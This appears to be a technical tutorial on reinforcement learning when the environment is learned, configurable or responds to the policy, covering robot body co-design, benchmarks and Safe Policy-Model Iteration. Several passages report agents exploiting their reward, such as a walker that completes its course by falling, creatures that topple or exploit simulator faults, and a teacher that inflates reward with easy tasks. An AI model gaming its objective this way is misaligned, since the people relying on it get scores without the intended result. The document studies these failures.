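# Reinforcement learning when the environment is learned or changes along with the policy

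## What it means for the environment to be learned or to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a board game, the physics of a simulated robot, or a website with its users. Usually, someone defines the environment before training, and only the agent's behaviour changes. In other cases, the environment is itself learned or changes along with the agent's behaviour. An engineer may design a robot's body together with the way it walks. A second program may write the agent's training tasks, or the agent may train inside a simulator that a neural network learned from data. People may also change their habits because of the system that serves them.

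### The standard model

The usual description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma, \mu)$:

- $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition model, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step.
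- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
- $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the process starts in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds for the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. Since chance enters at every step, one compares policies by the average return:

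$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it makes early rewards count for more (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

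*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), includes a three-state problem in which an agent starts at a crossroads. Action $a$ leads to a state called Good with probability $p$ and to a state called Bad with probability $1 - p$; action $b$ swaps these probabilities. Leaving Good gives a reward of 1, leaving Bad gives 0, and both lead back to the crossroads. If $p = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always picks $a$ has an 80% chance of a reward at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its return is $0.8 \times (0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots) = 0.8 \times 0.9/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 3.79. The return from always picking $b$ is about 0.95.

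The number $p$ belongs to the environment, and the calculation used the same $p$ for both policies, as reinforcement learning usually assumes. Let $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ be the transition model and the reward function that hold when the agent runs policy $\pi$. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes conventional reinforcement learning as the special case in which $P_\pi = P$ and $r_\pi = r$ for every policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) adds that the classic framework also assumes that both stay the same while the agent is learning.

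This assumption is weaker than it may sound. The rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action stays fixed, but the agent's actions still move the environment from state to state, and two policies in the same MDP may visit almost entirely different states. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "virtual drift", a change in what the agent observes, from "real drift", a change in which actions are best in the same circumstances. Any learning agent causes virtual drift as it begins to act differently. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object also faces virtual drift. It faces real drift if touching a familiar object used to earn a reward and now brings a punishment.

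### Why a fixed MDP has one policy that is best from every state

In a fixed MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that achieves the highest possible return from every state at once, so there is no trade-off between starting states. Such a policy, which Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal, needs no memory or randomness.

Let $v(s)$ stand for the best average return from state $s$. These values have to satisfy the Bellman equation:

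$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

The right-hand side of the equation defines a procedure that takes one list of state values and returns another. If two lists differ by at most $d$ in any state, the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Repeating the procedure therefore shrinks every difference to zero, so exactly one list, $v^*$, solves the equation. A policy that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state has value $v^*$. If any other policy starts in state $s$, acts for one step and is then credited with $v^*$ at the state it reaches, its total is at most $v^*(s)$, because the maximum already covers its choice of action. The same bound holds for any number of steps, and discounting makes the credited value negligible as that number grows. The other policy's own return is therefore at most $v^*(s)$ in every state, even if its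 actions depend on the full history.

The maximum in state $s$ ranges only over the actions in $s$. The agent can choose an action for each state separately because its choice in $s$ does not change the transition probabilities out of any other state.

The guarantee can fail when the transition models of two states are linked, because the best behaviour in one state can then depend on whether the agent might have started in the other. Grand-Clément shows this for robust decision problems, in which a planner commits to a policy and an adversary then sets the transition model, within limits, to make the return as low as possible. Suppose there are two possible starting states, a single number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs both, and the discount factor is 0, so that only the first reward counts. In the first state, the better action gives an average reward of $1 - p$. In the second, the agent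 can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a risky one with average reward $2p - 1$. If the agent is sure to start in the second state, it should always choose the safe action, because the adversary would respond to any use of the risky one by setting $p = 0$. If the two starting states are equally likely, always choosing the safe action guarantees only 0, since the adversary can set $p = 1$ and reduce the first state's reward to 0 as well. Choosing the risky action half the time in the second state instead gives an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2p - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$ whatever $p$ is.

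An adversary that moves second is an extreme case of an environment that depends on the policy. Milder dependence causes similar problems. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study decision processes in which rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. They find that the optimal policy can depend on where the process starts, that every optimal policy may have to randomise, and that the Bellman equation for the optimum no longer holds. The crossroads example shows why randomising can be necessary. Suppose the agent picks $a$ with probability $x$, and $p = 1 - x$. The agent then reaches Good with probability $2x(1 - x)$, which is zero if it always picks $a$ or always picks $b$. The best policy picks each with probability one half and reaches Good half the time, for a return of about 2.37.

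### Four kinds of environment that are easily confused

People say that an agent "does not know" its environment, or that the environment "changes", and mean quite different things.

The environment may be unknown but fixed, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) describes the dynamics in this case as "fixed, unknown and out of the control of the agent". Suppose $p$ at the crossroads is either 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which. It can flip a coin for its first move, see where it ends up, and from then on stick to the action that leads to Good. By Grand-Clément's formula, this earns 4.29 at $\gamma = 0.9$ for either value of $p$, while no memoryless policy can guarantee more than 2.37. An agent that knew $p$ from the start would earn 4.74. The difference of 0.45 is the learner's regret, the gap between the best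 return possible in an environment and the return the agent gets there. Here the regret comes entirely from not knowing $p$, since the environment doesn't change.

An environment may also drift for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of work on agents that keep learning, gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets one pattern of traffic and demand in the morning rush hour and another at lunchtime. An environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from, so researchers assume some regularity, for instance that change is slow or that long steady stretches separate the jumps. The review also shows that a drifting MDP can be rewritten as a fixed one by making time a hidden part of the state. The agent then no longer sees the whole state, and in partially observed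 problems there is in general no memoryless policy that is best from every state (*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, 2015). Drift can therefore also remove the guarantee that such a policy exists, but because the agent is missing information, not because its policy affects the environment.

In other cases, someone selects or builds the environment. Metelli and colleagues mention a driver who can change a car's tyres or engine settings as well as the driving style, and a street network whose planners can retime the traffic lights. They call the formal model a configurable MDP. If someone could set $p$ at the crossroads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the best setting would be 0.9 for an agent that picks $a$, with a return of 4.26, and 0.3 for an agent that picks $b$, with a return of 3.32. Because the environment and the policy have to fit each other, it makes little sense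 to call either one good by itself.

Finally, the environment may change in response to the policy without anyone deliberately adjusting it. For example, recommender systems change who uses a platform and how those people behave on it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) uses this as one of its examples in introducing the field of the same name. The paper distinguishes this setting from drift because the environment reacts to the deployed policy rather than changing arbitrarily. The changes therefore follow a pattern that depends on the policy and can be learned.

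Khetarpal and colleagues sort these cases more coarsely. They call change passive when it is independent of the agent's behaviour, active when the agent influences it, and hybrid when it is a mixture of the two. "Active" then covers both an agent that generates its own practice levels and one whose behaviour alters the world it acts in. It seems better to separate these two cases, because whoever builds an environment has a purpose for it and can usually rebuild it, whereas the world's response to a deployed agent occurs whether or not anyone intended it.

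Drift and response can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a log of transitions records the changes but not their causes. The distinction also depends on scale. A single taxi has almost no effect on rush-hour demand, but a fleet large enough to alter where people wait for a ride partly determines the demand it learns from. If the fleet's operator mistakes this response for drift and retrains after every change in demand, each retraining can change demand again and trigger the next one.

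The cases considered here are selected environments, environments that respond to the policy, and learned simulators, which are neither. With a learned simulator, the real environment may stay fixed, but the policy trains in a copy estimated from data, and the copy can change whenever new data come in. This calls for caution because, as Grand-Clément explains, returns depend on the transition probabilities in a rather complicated way, so it is unclear whether a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities will do well under others, even close ones.

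These ideas are not new. Metelli and colleagues cite Satia and Lave's 1973 work on transition probabilities that the planner knows only imprecisely, and Bowerman's 1974 work on transition probabilities that change over time. The best-known precursor of joint design is probably Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures, whose bodies and controllers evolved together in simulation.

### Three questions to ask of every case

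The agent itself or an outside supervisor may change the environment, and Metelli and colleagues allow for both. The change may also come from a second learning program, or from many users or drivers who adapt individually, with no single party responsible for the overall change.

The environment can change on different timescales. A designer may settle it before training starts, a teacher program may alter it between practice runs, and users may take months to react to a finished product. In the early work on performative reinforcement learning, the environment reacts to each new policy at once, and Mandal notes a later extension in which it adjusts gradually over several deployments. Which mathematics applies depends on how fast the environment changes relative to the agent. If the environment settles before the agent's next update, the agent faces a series of fixed MDPs. Each is guaranteed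 to have a policy that is best from every state, but that guarantee does not determine where the series leads. If the environment and the agent change at the same pace, there is no fixed MDP to solve.

Changes to the environment can serve different objectives. In a configurable MDP the environment and the policy serve the same return, while in a robust MDP an adversary works against it. A training environment may serve another purpose. Metelli and colleagues distinguish changes that raise the agent's final performance from changes that only speed up its learning, and they observe that earlier work on the second kind altered a simulation but left the underlying environment unchanged. The objective can also depend on who controls the environment. In one of their examples, a supermarket supervisor moves products around to make customers as satisfied as possible. A supervisor whose bonus depended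 on sales would probably arrange them differently.

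## Learning a robot's body together with its policy

In an MDP, everything the policy does not decide is part of the environment, including the agent's body. A robot with longer legs moves differently under the same motor commands, so it has a different transition model. Leg length is therefore an environment parameter, one of the adjustable quantities that determine an environment's dynamics or reward. A program that searches for leg lengths and a way of walking at the same time changes both the environment and the policy.

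Karl Sims created his virtual creatures in this way. They were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks turned their sensor readings into forces at the joints. The creatures that moved fastest left the most offspring. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, applied a deliberately simple version of the idea to standard reinforcement learning tasks. In it, the number of limbs stays fixed and only their sizes change.

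### One update for the body and the policy

Ha puts everything the program has to learn into one list of numbers, $w$. For the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, $w$ holds about 4,200 neural network weights and 36 body dimensions: three for each of the three parts of each leg. At the start of an episode, the program builds the body $w$ describes. The network $w$ describes then controls this body until the episode ends, and the total reward is the score $R(w)$.

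The learning algorithm is a population-based version of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It keeps a normal distribution for every entry $w_j$, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Let $\theta$ stand for all these means and deviations, and $p_\theta(w)$ for the probability density of drawing the list $w$. The aim is to raise the average score of a random draw:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}[R(w)]$$

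In each generation the algorithm draws $N$ candidates $w^1, \dots, w^N$, scores them, and estimates the direction in which $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{R(w^1)\, g^1 + \dots + R(w^N)\, g^N}{N}, \qquad \text{where } g^i = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^i)$$

The term $g^i$ is the change in $\theta$ that would make candidate $i$ more likely to come up again. Multiplying it by $R(w^i)$ gives high-scoring candidates a stronger pull. For normal distributions the term has a simple form:

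$$\nabla_{\mu_j} \log p_\theta(w^i) = \frac{w^i_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \nabla_{\sigma_j} \log p_\theta(w^i) = \frac{(w^i_j - \mu_j)^2 - \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^3}$$

The algorithm then moves $\theta$ a small step, of size $\alpha$, in the estimated direction. The mean moves towards the values of high-scoring candidates. The standard deviation grows if those candidates lay more than one standard deviation from the mean, and shrinks if they lay closer.

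Suppose one entry sets the length of a thigh, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. One candidate has the value $+1$ and scores 300, and another has $-1$ and scores 200. The estimated gradient for the mean is $(300 \times 1 + 200 \times (-1))/2 = 50$, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ the mean rises to 0.05 and the next generation has slightly longer thighs on average. The standard deviation stays the same because both candidates were exactly one standard deviation from the mean.

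These formulas are the same whether $w_j$ is a network weight or a body parameter, such as the size of a thigh. The algorithm only has to measure $R(w)$, so it needs no gradients of the return with respect to the environment parameters. It also doesn't use the timing of rewards within an episode, which suits body parameters because the program chooses them once, before the first step. However, it needs many episodes. Ha used 192 candidates per generation and averaged each score over 16 episodes, so a single update took 3,072 episodes.

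### What the learned bodies looked like and how they scored

Ha let every body dimension grow or shrink by up to 75% but kept the material density and motor settings fixed. In the run that Ha describes in most detail, the Ant with its original body averaged a score of 3,447 over 100 trials, and the Ant that learned its body averaged 5,789. All but one of the learned Ant's leg parts grew longer, most of them by 33% to 74%, and all became much thinner. Its rear legs were also larger than its front legs, whereas the original Ant is symmetric.

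The second robot, the Bipedal Walker, carries a fixed payload on two legs across random terrain and solves the task by averaging more than 300 points over 100 trials. On nearly flat ground, it scored only slightly higher with the learned body (359) than with the original (347), though it now hopped on its legs as if they were springs. The hard version of the task adds obstacles, hills and pits. Training on a 96-core machine took about 4,600 generations, or 40 hours, to solve this version with the original body, but only about 1,400 generations, or 12 hours, with a learnable one. The final scores differed less, at 335 with the learned body and 313 with the original.

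Since a single run may be lucky, Ha repeated each experiment ten times. The averages and standard deviations across runs were:

| Task | Original body | Learned body | Learned body, reward for smaller legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,139 ± 189 | 5,267 ± 631 | not run |
| Bipedal Walker | 345 ± 1 | 354 ± 2 | 330 ± 4 |
| Bipedal Walker, hard | 300 ± 12 | 326 ± 13 | 312 ± 12 |

The worst of the ten Ants with learned bodies (4,427) beat the best Ant with the original body (3,447). On the hard course, the scores of walkers with learned and original bodies overlapped, but nine of the ten with learned bodies passed 300 points, compared with five with the original body.

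For the last column, Ha multiplied the reward during training by $1 + \log(A_0/A)$, where $A_0$ is the original leg area and $A$ the new one. On easy ground, training without this factor shrank the legs to 33% of their original area. Training with it shrank them to 8% and lowered the plain score from 359 to 323. With natural logarithms, the factor is about 2.1 at 33% and 3.5 at 8%, so the smaller legs raised the training reward by about half despite the lower score. They also made the walker less reliable, increasing the standard deviation over 100 trials from 0.2 points to 68. On the hard course, legs that small could not handle the obstacles, and training reduced the leg area only to 27% of the original.

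### A better walker or an easier task

The two scores in each comparison come from different MDPs, so a higher score does not by itself show that the policy is better. The new body may make higher scores possible, or it may only make a good policy easier to find. On the hard course, much of the gain seems to come from a good policy being easier to find, since the original body can also solve the task and the final scores differ by less than a tenth, while training time fell by 70%. The Ant's results are harder to interpret because the original body's best possible score may be lower, or the algorithm may not have reached it.

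Whether making a task easier counts as success depends on the purpose. Ha points out that the standard bodies are rarely the best ones for their tasks, and that some were designed to make learning difficult. An engineer who wants a robot to cross rough ground should be pleased with a body that makes this easy, since the terrain and the payload are unchanged. But someone comparing two learning algorithms should not let one of them alter the test by changing the body.

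Learning the body becomes a problem when the new body makes the task easy by removing the part that mattered. The web version of *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* has a "Bloopers" section on what happened without the size limits. Early in training, the walker usually developed long rear legs, which let it tumble further along the course. The normal setup multiplies each original dimension by $1 + 0.75\tanh(w_k)$, which lies between 0.25 and 1.75. When Ha replaced this with $\exp(w_k)$, which has no upper bound, training produced an extremely tall walker that "solved" the task by falling over and landing at the exit.

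This walker is a success by the algorithm's score, which measures progress along the course, and a tall enough body makes progress by falling. The update does not distinguish a leg that helps with walking from one that makes walking unnecessary. The designer's goals for the body affect the update only through the limits and the reward terms.

The limits also shape the result when nothing goes visibly wrong. In the detailed run on easy ground, all four leg widths ended at exactly 25% of the original, the smallest value allowed, so a different limit would presumably have given a different robot. When a dimension ends at its limit, the simulation may be leaving out a disadvantage, such as the risk that thin legs will break. Ha suggests adding material strength and safety factors for practical design work.

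Sims had encountered the falling problem in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how he scored creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, some with a somersault to gain extra distance. Sims kept the score and the range of possible bodies but gave each creature time to collapse before he began measuring its movement.

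Changing the score is riskier. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, which a motionless tower can maximise. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved nearly tenfold on this measure by growing a long pole with a heavy head and swinging the foot of the pole into the air as they fell.

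These bodies exploit the score, but the simulated physics is correct, since a real tower would also fall over. Other bodies exploit faults in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots evolved in a program that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and their lower parts sank into the ground between steps. When the program pushed them back out, it gave them energy they had not generated, and they vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers repaired the simulator and raised the minimum body size. Agents with fixed bodies can exploit such faults too, but a learner that controls the body has many more ways to do so.

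### One policy for many bodies

Ha's network receives only the usual sensor readings and no description of the robot's body. Because the algorithm draws body dimensions and network weights independently, it tests each new body with weights that suit the current average body. A promising but unusual body may therefore score badly.

Schaff, Yunis and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. They keep a distribution $p_\phi(\omega)$ over designs $\omega$ and train a single policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \omega)$ that receives the design as an input, so it can learn to control a short-legged robot differently from a long-legged one. The objective is the average return over both:

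$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

The design distribution starts as a mixture of eight broad normal distributions. For the first 100 million simulated steps, the program trains only the policy, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. After that, it also updates the means and variances of the distributions, using the same score-weighted formula as Ha. At regular intervals it tests 100 designs from each distribution and discards the half of the distributions that did worse. In the final phase it fixes one design and trains the policy only for that design.

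This saves a lot of training. Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next design, had to train a new policy for each design and tried only about ten in the same number of steps. Schaff and colleagues ran their method eight times for each robot. On level ground, all eight one-legged Hoppers and all eight Ants beat every competitor, including the standard designs and a random search with three times as many steps. Seven of the eight two-legged Walkers also did, while the eighth learned to walk on its knees.

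On a five-degree slope, seven of the eight Ants learned to stand still. The reward included a term for staying upright, and early in training the policy could not move most of the sampled bodies forward, so standing was the safer choice. As the designs changed, they drifted towards large bodies that balance with little energy, which made walking even harder. The learner had adapted the body to a bad policy, which made standing easier but kept it from learning to walk. When Schaff and colleagues halved the upright reward during training, all eight Ants walked and beat the competitors on the original reward. They note that the same change might also have helped the competitors.

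### The design gap

Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Design Gym*, a collection of test problems published in October 2026, give the general form of the problem. Let $E$ be the set of allowed bodies, $\Pi_e$ the set of policies that body $e$ can carry out, and $J(e, \pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in body $e$. The ceiling for a single body, and the ceiling for the whole problem, are

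$$J^\star(e) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_e} J(e, \pi), \qquad J^{\star\star} = \sup_{e \in E} J^\star(e)$$

where "sup" is the lowest upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever a best choice exists. The design gap of a body is $J^{\star\star} - J^\star(e)$, the return that remains out of reach however well the agent learns to use that body. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which $E$ has one member and the gap is zero.

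Take two bodies and two policies, with these returns:

| | Walking | Hopping |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 60 | 20 |
| Long legs | 30 | 100 |

The ceiling is 60 for short legs and 100 for long legs. The joint optimum, the pair of body and policy with the highest return, is long legs with hopping. The short-legged body has a design gap of 40.

The example also shows why a joint search can get stuck. A robot that walks on short legs earns 60. Changing only the legs lowers this to 30, and changing only the policy lowers it to 20, so a search that changes one at a time stops at 60. Schaff and colleagues conclude only that their method reaches a local optimum.

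One remedy is to judge a new body by what the policy will achieve after adapting to it. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the body moves first, the controller responds, and the body's update takes that response into account. In the paper's experiments, this gave more stable training and better final robots than standard PPO. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a different obstacle in *BodyGen*, whose method also adds and removes limbs. The steps that build the body earn no reward themselves, so the learning signal for them is weak. Correcting this imbalance and improving how bodies are described to the network raised performance by an average of 60% over earlier methods.

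### Four methods with equal computing time

Newatia and colleagues compared four methods on 35 problems, with five four-hour runs each on matched hardware. The problems include robots, racing cars, warehouse layouts, electricity grids and teams of Pokémon, since a "body" can be any design fixed before the agent acts.

- CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, searches over network weights and body dimensions as one list, much as Ha did.
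- FastTD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, treats the choice of body as the first action of each episode.
- PPO+NGOpt alternates between training the policy with PPO and proposing new bodies with a general-purpose optimiser.
- LOKI, from *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), sorts similar bodies into clusters and trains one shared policy for each cluster.

Given equal time, FastTD3 came first on 13 of the 35 problems, CMA-ES and PPO+NGOpt on 9 each, and LOKI on 4. In that time, CMA-ES got through a median of 1.2 billion simulated steps per run and LOKI through 24 million. When Newatia and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, the winner changed on 22 problems. The equal-time ranking therefore reflects how fast each program runs as well as how well it searches.

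In a more telling comparison, the researchers skipped the design search and trained a policy with PPO on the standard body for 22 of the problems. This beat all four joint methods on 9 of them. On the benchmark's version of the Ant, for example, it scored 6,436, while the best joint method scored 4,708. The best joint method won on the other 13, but this compares the best of four methods with a single one. PPO+NGOpt, which trains its policy in the same way, improved on the standard body by more than one standard deviation on only 3 of the 22.

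The joint methods could have chosen the standard body, so the joint ceiling is at least as high as what PPO reached with it. They lost because they did not find an equally good pair of body and policy within four hours, so their defeats do not show that the standard bodies were already the best. A measured gain can therefore differ widely from the design gap. In the example with two bodies, the gap is 40, but the measured gain is −5 if training on short legs reaches 55 and the joint search has reached only 50 when time runs out.

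Co-Design Gym also has rules against designs that make a task trivial or that could not be built. In the ball-catching task, a robot earns the full reward only if all its legs are on the ground, which discourages unstable leaps. A program may change the body mid-episode during training but not during evaluation, since no physical robot could do so. A grasping task rejects fingertips with walls thinner than 0.3 millimetres. Such rules can also prevent learning. Every fingertip that FastTD3 proposed for the grasping task broke a rule and received the same penalty of −250, which gave the algorithm no information about which designs were closest to being valid.

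## Choosing the dynamics and the policy together: configurable decision processes

A robot's body is one example of an environment that someone can adjust within limits. Metelli and colleagues cover the general case with the configurable MDP, in which a set $\mathcal{P}$ of allowed transition models takes the place of the single model $P$. A second set, $\Pi$, contains the policies the agent can carry out. Solving a configurable MDP means finding the joint optimum, the pair with the highest return:

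$$(P^*, \pi^*) \in \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P},\; \pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, P)$$

The best environment depends on $\Pi$ as well as on the task. A car setup that suits a driver with quick reflexes may be a poor choice for a driver with slower reflexes on the same track.

### Why improving one side at a time can stop short

The crossroads from the introduction becomes a configurable MDP if someone can set $p$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Action $a$ leads to Good with probability $p$, and action $b$ with probability $1 - p$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns at the two extreme settings are:

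| | Always $a$ | Always $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.9$ | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| $p = 0.3$ | 1.42 | 3.32 |

The joint optimum is $a$ with $p = 0.9$. A search that adjusts the policy and the dynamics one at a time can get stuck at $b$ with $p = 0.3$, because changing either one alone lowers the return. The same thing happened with the short-legged robot.

Changing the policy and the dynamics together does not help if the steps are small. If the agent begins to pick $a$ with probability $x$ while $p$ rises by $\delta$, its chance of reaching Good becomes $0.7 - 0.4x - \delta + 2x\delta$. For small changes, the gain $2x\delta$ is much smaller than the losses $0.4x$ and $\delta$. A single step raises the chance of reaching Good only if the agent switches to $a$ more than three-quarters of the time and $p$ rises above 0.7.

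### Safe Policy-Model Iteration

Metelli and colleagues propose an algorithm called Safe Policy-Model Iteration (SPMI), which improves the policy and the transition model in small steps. Each round goes as follows:

1. For the current pair, compute the value $V(s)$ of each state, the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ there, and the value $U(s,a,s')$ of taking $a$ and landing in $s'$. The policy advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The model advantage, $U(s,a,s') - Q(s,a)$, measures how much better a next state is than the average outcome of that action.
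2. Choose a target policy $\bar\pi$ and a target model $\bar P$ with high average advantages.
3. Choose two step sizes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, between 0 and 1.
4. Mix the targets into the current pair: $\pi' = \alpha\bar\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi$ and $P' = \beta\bar P + (1-\beta)P$.

The algorithm stops when neither target offers an advantage above a small threshold.

The difficulty lies in choosing the step sizes. The advantages are averages over the states that the current pair visits, but the new pair will visit other states, where the changes may do harm. SPMI therefore relies on a lower bound that subtracts a penalty for moving far. Let $\mathbb{A}_\pi$ and $\mathbb{A}_P$ be the average advantages of the two targets, and $\Delta Q$ the largest difference between any two values of $Q$. Then

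$$J(\pi', P') - J(\pi, P) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha \mathbb{A}_\pi + \beta \mathbb{A}_P}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma\, \Delta Q}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\, D(\alpha, \beta)$$

$$D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha^2\, \bar d_\pi \hat d_\pi + \alpha\beta\,(\bar d_\pi \hat d_P + \bar d_P \hat d_\pi) + \gamma \beta^2\, \bar d_P \hat d_P$$

Here $\bar d_\pi$ is the average distance between the target policy and the current one, $\hat d_\pi$ is the largest distance in any state, and $\bar d_P$ and $\hat d_P$ are the same quantities for the model. The gain grows in proportion to the step size and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough step towards a target with a positive advantage is guaranteed to give a net gain.

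Suppose the agent at the crossroads chooses between $a$ and $b$ by flipping a coin, and $p = 0.6$, which gives a return of 2.37. Changing $p$ gives no advantage yet, because a coin flip reaches Good half the time whatever $p$ is. The target policy always picks $a$, and the bound is $0.47\alpha - 23.7\alpha^2$. It is highest at $\alpha = 0.01$, so the agent now picks $a$ 50.5% of the time. Going straight to the target would have raised the return to 2.84, but the bound must also hold in worse cases than this one. Once the agent favours $a$, raising $p$ has an advantage too, and further rounds lead to the joint optimum. If $p$ had started at 0.4, the same procedure would have led to $b$ and $p = 0.3$.

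The best step always lies on the boundary of the square of possible step sizes, which means that at least one of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is 0 or 1. This is because the middle term of $D$, the extra penalty for moving the policy and the dynamics at once, is large enough to make the bound shaped like a saddle instead of a hill. Every point inside the square lies on a straight line along which the bound curves upwards, so following that line in one of its two directions raises the bound until the line meets an edge. SPMI therefore compares only four candidates, one for each edge. For each candidate, it either leaves the policy or the dynamics unchanged or moves it all the way to its target, and then computes how far to move the other.

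"Safe" in the algorithm's name means that the return never falls from one round to the next. This matters for a factory that cannot tolerate a drop in performance while its controller is learning, although the guarantee assumes that the algorithm knows the available transition models. The guarantee covers only the return, not safety in the wider sense, so the algorithm can still arrive at a design like Ha's walker, which completed its course by falling onto the exit.

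### A student and a racing car

Metelli and colleagues tested SPMI on two small problems. In one, a student assigns numbers to letters, and an automatic teacher, acting as the environment, presents statements such as "A + C = 3". The student receives a reward of 1 whenever the current assignment fits the statement, but can change the numbers only a little at a time. The simplest version has two letters with values 0 or 1, and the student can change one letter per turn. Learning both the policy and the teacher gave a higher return than learning only one of them. SPMI learned an almost optimal policy first and then adjusted the teacher, because changing the teacher raises the return little while the student still answers badly.

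The reward counts fitting answers, so a teacher can also raise it by presenting statements the student can already satisfy. The higher return therefore does not show that the student learned more.

Across eight versions of this task, SPMI needed between 2,839 and 20,345 rounds and finished first or second on six. A variant that had to alternate between policy and teacher had not finished after 50,000 rounds on two of them. These are large numbers of rounds for problems with 12 to 112 states, and tiny steps like the one at the crossroads are a likely reason.

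In the other problem, a car has to reach the finish of a track drawn on a grid. Its configuration is a mixture of extreme setups. One pair trades stability at high speed against stability at low speed, where stability is the probability that the car does what the driver intends. Another pair trades engine power against the risk of a breakdown. On one track, the best configuration mixed the two stability setups. SPMI first moved to maximum high-speed stability, which made driving easier to learn, and later went back to the mixture. Learning the policy first and then the configuration gave almost the same final return as SPMI. On another track, where the engine was also adjustable, SPMI converged faster than the alternatives.

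Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that SPMI can stop at a local optimum, and they construct an example in which the agent has no choices. A single parameter blends two extreme transition models, and blending them makes a large punishment more likely. If the punishment is 10, their formula gives a return of 0.54 at one extreme, 0.10 at the other and −0.44 halfway between. If SPMI starts at the extreme where the return is 0.10, it never moves, because it guarantees that the return won't fall and every route to the better extreme begins with a loss.

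Another of their examples shows that a configurable MDP may have no environment that is best from every state. To earn a reward, the agent must move from state A to state B and then to state C. A parameter $\omega$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability of the first move to $0.9 - 0.8\omega$ and the probability of the second to $0.1 + 0.8\omega$. Starting from A, the best setting is $\omega = 0.5$, which gives a 25% chance of reaching C. Starting from B, the best setting is $\omega = 1$, which gives a 90% chance. As in the robust problem in the introduction, the transitions out of two states depend on the same parameter, so we cannot optimize them separately.

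### Could one larger MDP do the same job?

A natural objection is that configurable MDPs are unnecessary, since choosing the environment could be one more action. The strongest version of this objection comes from the framework's own literature. *Exploiting Environment Configurability in Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2020) proves that a configurable MDP in which agent and configurator share a reward is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose actions are pairs $(a, s')$, so the agent chooses both its action and the next state. Standard MDP theory then applies, including the guarantee that some policy is best from every state.

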